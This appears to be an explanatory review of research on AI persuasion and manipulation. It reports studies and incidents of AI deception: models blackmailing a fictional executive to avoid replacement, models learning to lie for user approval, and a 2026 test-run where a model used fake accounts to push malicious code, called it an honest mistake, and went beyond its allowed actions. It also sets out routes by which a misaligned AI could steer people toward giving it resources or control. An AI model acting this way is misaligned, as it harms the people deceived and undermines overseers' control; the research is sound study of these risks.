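*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar view, that people are not gullible and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The researchers had told the AI that it could lie. When it argued for the theories, it raised belief in them substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the AI that promoted the theories as more informative than the one that debunked them, and afterwards they trusted AI more.

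This result is compatible with Mercier's account. If people accept good arguments, a system can mislead them by inventing evidence, especially in a chat where they have no time to check it. A later correction also reversed the effect, and the debunking AI greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the AI that promoted conspiracy theories had little influence on them. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. A misaligned AI might not follow such an instruction, but a person can still check its claims with a colleague or another system.

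### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

People open chatbots by choice, whereas political campaigns have to interrupt them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could influence its users without telling them. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against their user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. These assistants were to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation, and at most once per session. Other participants kept an ordinary assistant, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive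 chat about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. That is 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on the proposal, a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the result by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

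Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had picked it because it connects to everyday topics such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the users in the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then put an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy in everyone's app, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject. It came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

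The rarity of persuasive messages only partly explains the weak effect. Even among people who received one, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more opportunities to persuade them received more than twice as many such messages but were no more persuaded. The messages were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their weak effect fits the finding that persuasion depends on volume.

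The small effect was not due to weak models, since the same two models shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single open conversation in a separate test. In a side experiment before the main one, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a similar hidden instruction to present social media more favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the eight-week test, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. The slant was again undisclosed, but this time people were already talking about the subject.

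Users also became slightly suspicious. People in the covert group rated the statement that the assistant was trying to persuade them about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the ordinary assistant did. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences in averages don't show that anyone worked out what the assistant was doing. A company might lose a few customers this way, but faint suspicion among many users could be worse for a misaligned AI in a job where one complaint leads to an investigation.

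Velez and colleagues point out that their design could overstate or understate an AI's persuasiveness. It could overstate persuasiveness because attitudes on basic income should be easy to move, while persuasion on abortion or immigration would probably be harder. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. It could understate persuasiveness because they kept the instruction restrained, they did not train the models to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. The assistant also followed a fixed rule, whereas a system with its own goal could choose which users to target and when, and could drop an approach that was failing.

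### Where current systems rank

Linch, whose case for worrying about superhuman persuasion appeared in the previous section, tries to combine the two kinds of evidence in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published in October 2026. The article divides persuasive ability into four rough tiers:

1. the median human
2. the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating
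3. the best humans in a particular field, such as top comedians at comedy
4. genuinely superhuman persuasion

Linch's best guess, held with moderate uncertainty, is that current AI systems are between the first and second tiers. The experiments suggest a higher tier, but Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. One reason to discount the experiments is that they are contrived. For instance, the donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth study were fractions of a pound, and people may decide differently about larger sums.

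Linch also describes evidence that experiments can underestimate how persuasive AI is. OpenAI had GPT-4o write arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Reviewers rated the arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran accounts on the real forum using the same model, and those accounts changed people's minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of users. The model lied about its identity, posing at various times as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, since an AI that wanted power would be unlikely to follow a research ethics code.

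The Zurich accounts operated outside the lab, and nobody paid the people they argued with. But those people had asked to hear opposing arguments, so they gave the AI the attention that campaigns struggle to get. This result fits Tadepalli's explanation as well as Linch's. AI does well where people are ready to listen, even when no researcher has arranged for them to.

Tadepalli writes that AI systems are, on paper, superhuman at persuasion, while Linch places them below the typical professional. Much of this difference comes from how they define persuasion. Linch includes seizing attention, building relationships and changing what a whole society finds acceptable to discuss, so failing to reach people counts as a lack of persuasive skill. Someone who counts only what happens once a conversation has begun would rank current systems higher. The systems would still not count as superhuman, because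 they have beaten champion debaters and experienced canvassers only in text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians, or any conversation by voice or in person.

These rankings may also be out of date. Linch notes that academic research lags behind AI systems, and the last conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments took place in May 2026.

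### What a misaligned AI would need

The chatbots in the midterms had to get strangers to reply, so their failure is poor evidence about an AI that people already consult, such as an office assistant whose colleagues ask it questions every day. Tadepalli similarly limits his claim to direct political and social media persuasion, setting aside cases such as an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

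As the eight-week experiment showed, an AI can influence its regular users on a topic only if they discuss that topic with it. Users in the experiment rarely discussed basic income, and politics is a small part of what people use chatbots for. Only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. But the agent in the first section that wanted more servers would not have to wait for the topic to come up, because servers are part of the engineer's job and the engineer might well ask it how many to buy. That situation looks more like the side experiment on social media than the main one, although no experiment has tested it.

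The experiments also fall well short of showing that people would obey an AI. The advantage of 6 points on a 100-point scale was in what people said about a policy, which they could say without risking anything. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after 14 minutes might still refuse to hand over a password. The £1 that participants could give to Save the Children came from the researchers, and most people consider the cause good. None of these studies asked anyone to break a rule, keep a secret from an employer or risk a job, which is what a misaligned AI might need from an administrator.

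Average effects are more useful for predicting the outcome of an election than of a takeover attempt. A candidate needs thousands of votes, so a response rate of 1% is a serious problem. An AI looking for a few helpers could contact many people and concentrate on those who answered. Getting 10,000 replies to 1.1 million texts would be plenty, but more than a million people could then report the AI. If it needed the help of a particular official, it could not choose the most receptive person, and an average shift of a few points would give it little assurance of success.

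In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 85% of the effect of one conversation had faded within months, so an AI that relied on a single chat would have to get what it wanted quickly. An assistant that someone uses every day could repeat its message. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of the brief mentions they tested grew over eight weeks, but nobody has run the same test with long conversations on a subject that the user keeps bringing up.

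## How could an AI steer people without exceptional eloquence?

The experiments in the previous section measured how well AI systems argue. But people also change what they do when someone offers them a good deal, when they see different evidence, or when they expect other people to act differently. An AI that talked no better than a competent salesperson could use all three, so premise 4 could hold even if AI never becomes unusually good at arguing.

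### Deals that benefit both sides

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get people to do something is to convince them that it is in their interests, and that the easiest way to convince them is to find something that really is. He thinks most persuasion works this way and doesn't require manipulation. In the first section's terms, the offer is an inducement, and giving true evidence in its favour is persuasion.

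Binder compares a skilled persuader to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy or sell a share. The market maker buys at a slightly lower price than it sells and keeps the difference. In return, sellers don't have to wait for a buyer, and the market maker bears the risk of holding the share until it sells. Everyone gains, even though the market maker produces nothing tangible.

An AI dealing with one person would soon run out of useful things to offer, but if it knew what many people had and wanted, it could arrange trades among them. Suppose the agent from the first section, which wants more servers, also handles correspondence for several teams in a company. One team has spare money but needs a designer, and another has a bored designer and a project short of money. The agent proposes a swap, both teams are better off, and both managers are more inclined to approve its next request.

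Binder's main example of a human market maker is Lyndon Johnson, as Robert Caro describes him in the biography *Master of the Senate*. When Johnson became Democratic leader in the US Senate, the job had little formal authority, and his two predecessors had both lost their seats. Senators mostly received committee places by seniority, so they often had places they did not much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as tradable and persuaded senators to swap them. He also learned who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass, and who only needed to be seen voting for it. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they knew he had got them what they wanted and might not do so again if they displeased him.

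A sufficiently intelligent AI could do this on a much larger scale, because it could keep track of far more people and search through far more possible trades. Binder treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since an AI that was also willing to lie would have more options. Even this lower bound is likely to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent system. He also expects the advantage to grow, because people tell a helpful AI more about what they want, which helps it find more trades. Its cut of each trade can also buy it more information and access.

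The lower bound is higher when people have failed to make more good trades for themselves. Johnson found plenty because seniority had matched senators to committees badly. An AI might find fewer in a market where people already trade freely. Some of the things a misaligned AI needs are also hard to get honestly. A manager can properly approve a bigger budget in return for good service, but an administrator who hands over a password risks being fired, and few honest offers would make up for that.

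### When fair deals leave people worse off

Everyone who accepts such a deal may benefit from it and still wish the AI were less powerful. Binder points out that someone who refuses loses the whole benefit and does almost nothing to stop others from accepting.

Suppose an AI offers each of 1,000 people a deal worth $100 to them. Each deal also gives the AI a little more power, which costs every one of the 1,000 people 20 cents. Accepting leaves a person $99.80 better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if everyone accepts, each person gains $100 and loses $200 across the 1,000 deals, ending up $100 worse off than if the AI had never made an offer.

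The same thing happens whenever a deal costs each person more than 10 cents and less than $100. If the cost is lower, the deals leave everyone better off even after counting the AI's extra power, and if it is higher, people would refuse out of self-interest. Within that range, nobody has to deceive anyone, and telling people exactly what is happening would not change what is best for each of them. Only an agreement or rule that covers the whole group would help.

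Here the AI deals with people one at a time, and nobody negotiates for the group. In the bargains in the second section, people negotiated as a whole and could threaten to stop producing what the AI needed.

Competition could reduce the AI's share, since rival market makers accept smaller cuts and rival AIs might make people better offers. Binder also considers a "guardian-angel AI" that would compare the offers and negotiate for its user. But he doubts that the competitors would stay evenly matched, because an AI that finds slightly better trades can use the proceeds to increase its lead.

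### How a true test can mislead

An AI could also influence a decision by choosing which facts people find out. The standard economic model of this is Bayesian persuasion, in which one party decides what evidence to collect and another correctly updates its beliefs on that evidence by the rules of probability. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* connected the model to the danger of persuasive AI.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the model with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake, so she convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and whom to question, but the law requires him to report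 the full result.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge thinks each defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and acquits them all. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He wins the most convictions with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. With 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence | Total |
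|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the test points to guilt, the judge knows that 30 of the 60 defendants with that result are guilty. The probability of guilt is exactly 50%, so she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of all defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

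The fraction 3/7 comes from her 50% threshold. Call the share of innocent defendants whom the test wrongly implicates *x*. The test then points to guilt for 30 guilty people and 70*x* innocent ones, and the judge convicts as long as the innocent do not outnumber the guilty:

70*x* ≤ 30, so *x* ≤ 3/7

If *x* is any smaller, the prosecutor gets fewer convictions than he could. If it is any larger, a defendant the test implicates is more likely to be innocent than guilty, so the judge acquits everyone. The example assumes that she convicts when the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, but the result would be almost the same if she required slightly more. If the test implicated 42% of the innocent, slightly less than 3/7, the probability would be about 50.5% and she would convict 59.4% of defendants.

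The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70. The investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. She considers these errors equally bad, but the prosecutor much prefers the convictions.

### Which decisions are vulnerable

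If the judge reasons correctly, the probabilities of guilt they assign must average 30%, the true share of guilty defendants, but those probabilities can be spread in different ways. The prosecutor's test leaves the judge certain that 40% of defendants are innocent and 50% sure that each of the others is guilty, which is just enough to convict. In general, if the share of guilty defendants is *p* and the judge convicts at a probability of *t* or more, with *t* above *p*, the prosecutor's best test gets convictions in *p*/*t* of cases. If the threshold were 90% instead of 50%, the prosecutor could get convictions in only 33% of cases, slightly more than the 30% who are guilty.

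The method works because the judge has to choose between two options. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the prosecutor couldn't change the average fine by choosing a different test, because the probability she assigned to guilt would still average 30%. Yes-or-no decisions with a low standard of proof are therefore easier to steer than gradual ones, and many of the decisions that matter to an AI, such as whether to grant it access, are yes-or-no.

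For example, suppose managers buy new servers whenever a shortage is at least 50% likely, and shortages occur in 30% of months. An agent trying to get more servers could propose a load test that detects every shortage but also gives a false alarm in three out of seven ordinary months. The managers would then buy servers in 60% of months. They could read the test's documentation, check its error rate and reason flawlessly, and still buy twice as often as they would with a perfect test.

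Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested whether AI systems can learn to reveal information strategically. They had language models try to change another model's views on debate topics, and found that stronger models succeeded more and adapted what they disclosed in ways that fit the theory of strategic persuasion. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a small model to persuade about as well as much larger ones. Its skill carried over to models it had not trained against. The listeners were also AI models, so the study does not show that people would respond in the same way. However, 45 people checked transcripts, and their assessments suggested that the listeners changed their beliefs in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts.

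Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* provides some evidence about people. When one participant chose what another would learn, the first used a noisy test and the second acted on its results, as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict.

### Commitment and rival sources

The prosecutor's success depends on two assumptions. The first is that he commits to the test, meaning that the judge knows how it works and he cannot change or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is often close to the truth. US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol patients if they want to publish in a major journal. The prosecutor could even be free to withhold results, as long as the judge knew which test he had run and could verify what he did report, because she would take his silence as a sign that the result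 hurt his case.

Against someone who reasons correctly, a sender without commitment can do no better than in this model and may do worse. A judge who knew that the prosecutor could invent results would give them less weight. But a sender may do better against someone who reasons badly. A judge who took every positive result as proof of guilt would convict all 100 defendants if the test was always positive.

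The other assumption is that the judge has no rival source of information. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who wants acquittals and can run any test the prosecutor can. In the only stable outcome, the judge learns the whole truth and convicts the 30 guilty defendants.

For example, half of the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's test implicates are guilty. The defence could run another test that proves two of them guilty and reveals nothing about the rest. Only 28 of the remaining 58 (about 48%) are guilty, so the judge acquits all 58. The prosecutor would then want to test those 58 again. As long as any doubt remains, one side can gain by reducing it.

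A rival source does not help much if it has the same interests as the first. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of a confessed terrorist on trial, where the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Both attorneys want to keep the CIA's methods secret from terrorist groups, and if they care about this enough, neither wants to reveal anything. Similarly, two AI systems that benefited from more computing power might both prefer that their users not learn whether the systems needed it.

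Competition can even reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each company can either reveal nothing or let patients find out whether its drug works for them.

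| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% of patients buy from it | 40% |
| Company reveals | 20% | 34% |

Suppose two rival drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing, even though both companies would sell more if they agreed to reveal. If each could also test its rival's drug, it would have a reason to do so, and patients could learn everything. A competing AI is therefore a better safeguard if it can check the first AI's claims than if it can only report on itself.

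People who rely on a single assistant might still benefit from having a choice. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) models someone who can consult only one source but chooses it after the sources have committed to what they will reveal. In the model, the person gets the full benefit of the information if the sources are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing participants revealed information publicly, one after the other, and together revealed more than one did alone.

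These results assume that tests cost nothing and that the listener can take in everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that no source in their model can drown out another with useless messages. An AI can write almost unlimited text for little money, and a busy official cannot read it all, so a rival's evidence might have little effect even if it is available.

### Changing what people expect of one another

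Some decisions depend mainly on what people expect others to do. Suppose ten managers are deciding whether to give an AI agent control of their company's budget. None wants to be in a small minority, so each will support the plan only if at least five others do. Support is public and nobody can withdraw it. Whether the plan is good or bad, all ten will support it if they all expect it to succeed, and none will if they all expect it to fail, so either expectation will turn out to be correct.

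The agent now falsely tells each manager in private that six of the others have agreed. If five managers believe it, they announce their support. The other five then see that five colleagues have agreed, so they join too, which makes the agent's claim true. If only four believe it, the others see only four supporters and stay out.

A small change in the agent's credibility can therefore greatly change the plan's chance of success. If each manager independently has a 30% chance of believing the message, the plan has a 15% chance of success. If each has a 50% chance of believing it, the plan's chance rises to 62%, and if each has a 70% chance, it rises to 95%. In practice, two managers could expose the lie by comparing what they were told, but only if one of them raises the subject.

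The message can also work on people who don't believe it. A manager who recognises the lie but expects five colleagues to believe it has the same reason to join. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books on social behaviour, makes this point about military coups. It draws on *Seizing Power*, for which Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for about 300 hours. Singh argues that officers want above all to be on the winning side, so they act more on what they expect other officers to do than on which side they prefer.

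This would explain why people who seize a radio station during a coup tend to announce that they have already won instead of explaining their cause. Singh calls this "making a fact". *Power Lies Trembling* retells his account of Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking Ghanaian soldier who took power with fewer than a dozen armed troops. The government had broadcast warnings about him and pleas not to cooperate, which made it look weak. Standing aside was the easiest choice for a soldier who had heard only rumours.

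Controlling the news does not guarantee that a coup will succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* criticises Singh for emphasising it so heavily, and points out that several coups, including the one in Turkey in 2016, failed even though the plotters took over national broadcasters. A coup's opponents can also shape expectations. When Soviet officials attempted a coup in 1991, Boris Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament and made speeches there while his allies spread rumours that the coup was collapsing. The plotters had him surrounded but delayed their assault until they lost heart. Coups show how much expectations matter, but they also involve armed men, so they are not examples of influence without force.

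An AI might be able to change expectations without lying, because people often misjudge what others think. *Power Lies Trembling* cites a 1970s study in which 18% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 47% believed that most white Americans did. An assistant that talked to all ten managers privately could learn which were keenest, get them to commit first, and then truthfully tell the others how many had agreed. Correcting such mistakes can help people, as it would have helped opponents of segregation, but the danger is that the AI would choose which mistakes to correct.

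### Would slightly superhuman skill be enough?

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI would not need unprecedented powers of persuasion, because people such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte have taken over countries with ordinary human ones. The post gives these examples in reply to a friend's objection that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice strange events and push back, so a society cannot be hacked as suddenly as a computer can. An AI could pick several ambitious people, help all of them, and concentrate on those who made progress.

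The author considers the objection that men like Lenin and Hitler were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, but an AI could also wait for a crisis or help cause one. Both men wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests more than luck. The post also names a subtler target, the head of an AI company, because the company's products reach a huge number of people and write much of the world's software. The author does not expect an AI to take power through human proxies, because there may be faster ways.

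The examples come from the few people who succeeded, and the author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many people at once would improve an AI's odds but also increase the risk of discovery. If each of 100 proxies had a 1% chance of taking power and a 1% chance of revealing what the AI was doing, independently of the others, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would take power and the same chance that at least one would expose the AI. The historical dictators also relied on soldiers and police, so their careers are weak evidence that influence alone is enough.

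A comment on the post raises the objection from the second section that evolution has already made humans good at persuasion, so machines may not be much better at it. The same argument applies to resisting persuasion, which the comment doesn't discuss, because people who were easy to exploit would have left fewer descendants. This fits Mercier's view that people are hard to fool.

The objection is somewhat weaker now that Hackenburg and colleagues have found that AI systems can persuade people better than champion debaters do in text conversations. It also applies mainly to persuasion as our ancestors practised it, in person and among people who knew each other. Another comment on the post notes that the cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as arguments. An AI that could only send text would find this hard to copy.

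Finding trades among thousands of people, designing a test with the right error rate, and estimating how many supporters each manager needs to see depend more on mathematics than on charisma. There was little evolutionary pressure for people to become good at these tasks or at defending themselves against someone who is good at them. Suspicion offers some protection, because people who distrust an AI may turn down even a good offer. But many senators traded with Johnson despite distrusting him, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing exactly what the prosecutor wants.

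## Do AI systems try to manipulate people without being told to?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell the AI what to argue for. A misaligned AI would have to start manipulating people without being told to, and current systems sometimes do. They have lied to simulated users to get better ratings, blackmailed a fictional executive, and in July 2026 used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer. In each case, the manipulation served an immediate reward or task. There is no good evidence that any of these systems was pursuing power over the longer term.

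An AI system may manipulate people for three reasons. A person may instruct it to. Training may reward it for winning approval, so that it learns to please or deceive the people who rate it. Or manipulation may help it with a task. Only the last two bear on premise 1, that a capable AI system has goals people would reject, because instructed manipulation is evidence about what the instructor wants.

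### With and without instructions

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, measured how much difference it makes to tell a model to manipulate people. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About a third of them read information cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to support the policy. In half of these conversations, the model was told to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other half it was told only to pursue the goal without inventing information or deceiving anyone.

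The researchers used another AI model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges, so the share containing a tactic could be higher than the 8.8% rate per response. If tactics occurred independently at that rate, 37% of conversations with five responses would contain at least one. The tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower.

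The study shows that a model with a goal will sometimes use fear or guilt to pursue it without being told to. Gemini did not choose its goal, so the study can't show whether a model would adopt one like it by itself.

These tactics did not reliably work. In the policy conversations, Gemini changed people's views more than the cards did, but its effect did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions, even though one produced more than three times as many manipulative responses. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made them distrust their surroundings. No tactic was associated with whether people then acted, for example by signing a petition. These are correlations, and a model might use guilt mainly on people who are already resisting.

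Gemini was most effective on investments, less effective on policy and least effective on health. When given only the goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences between supplements. The researchers suggest that safety training on medical topics may have made the model less engaging, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The health cards, which looked like reviews from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

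How often a model tried to manipulate people therefore did not predict how well it succeeded, and a test on one subject or in one country may not predict the results elsewhere. This makes it harder to set any threshold for dangerous manipulation, including the exploratory one that King describes in Google DeepMind's safety rules.

### Training that rewards approval

Many companies let users rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and could use these ratings to train the next version. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this kind of training by using reinforcement learning to reward language models for good ratings from simulated users. The users wanted help with tasks such as making a booking or talking through a personal problem. The models reliably learned to deceive without being told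 to. In one setting, a model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An auditor who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable ones.

Williams and Carroll tried continuing safety training alongside the training on ratings, and also tried using a second model to filter out problematic answers. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

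This is an example of goal misspecification, because users' approval is a poor measure of how much a model helps them. The experiments used fairly small models and simulated users with weaknesses the researchers had designed, so the results can't show how often this would happen in a real product. But real users also sometimes approve of conversations that harm them.

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had not intended to train the model to flatter users, though flattery is far from an attempt to gain power.

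### Blackmail in a fictional company

A model can also turn to manipulation or coercion during a task when a person stands in its way. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to the company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another system. The researchers did not suggest blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

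Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails contained one damaging secret and one urgent threat, and the model had few other ways to respond, so it might have been completing an obvious story. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and said it knew of no such case in real use. In another version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only acting out what it took to be fiction.

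Anthropic reported that its models from autumn 2025 onwards hardly ever used blackmail in these scenarios. By then the scenarios were famous, and newer models were also better at recognising tests. The low rates could reflect better values, familiarity with the test, or both.

### The fake accounts of July 2026

A year later, an AI system tried to deceive a real person. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

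XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried methods that the rules allowed, but they failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there that was unrelated to the test. To get in this way, it needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

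Mythos 5 proposed a change that contained malicious code and urged the maintainer to approve it. It used fake accounts to add pressure and make the change look safe. When another programmer warned publicly that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the institute found no resulting harm, though it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

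Anthropic called this behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in an assessment quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone or explicitly forbidden it to deceive outsiders, and UK AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, which may have pushed the model towards other methods. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where the task was solvable as intended.

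Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs involving Mythos 5 (21%). Not all of those actions involved manipulating people. The runs were part of a difficult hacking exercise without the usual safeguards, and UK AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### Did Mythos 5 treat the maintainer as real?

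During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to see them that way, its behaviour would be more like bluffing in a game than manipulating a person.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by replaying the run with simulated tools. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.

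Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay that included all 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it directly about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A further section instructing it not to attack had a much larger effect than the facts about the maintainer, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

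Six of the seven models in this comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Even so, asking a model whether it would be wrong to deceive someone is a poor way to predict whether it will.

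Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that an AI must be running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although the year was 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability does not explain the errors. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that led to finished tasks, whether or not it was sound, but they did not have enough information about Anthropic's training to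 check this.

The replays began when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the malicious code, so they tested only whether it would abandon a plan, not whether it would form one. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

### Newer models and the problem of recognising tests

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reasons models gave in their reasoning for not doing so. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

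| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
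| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

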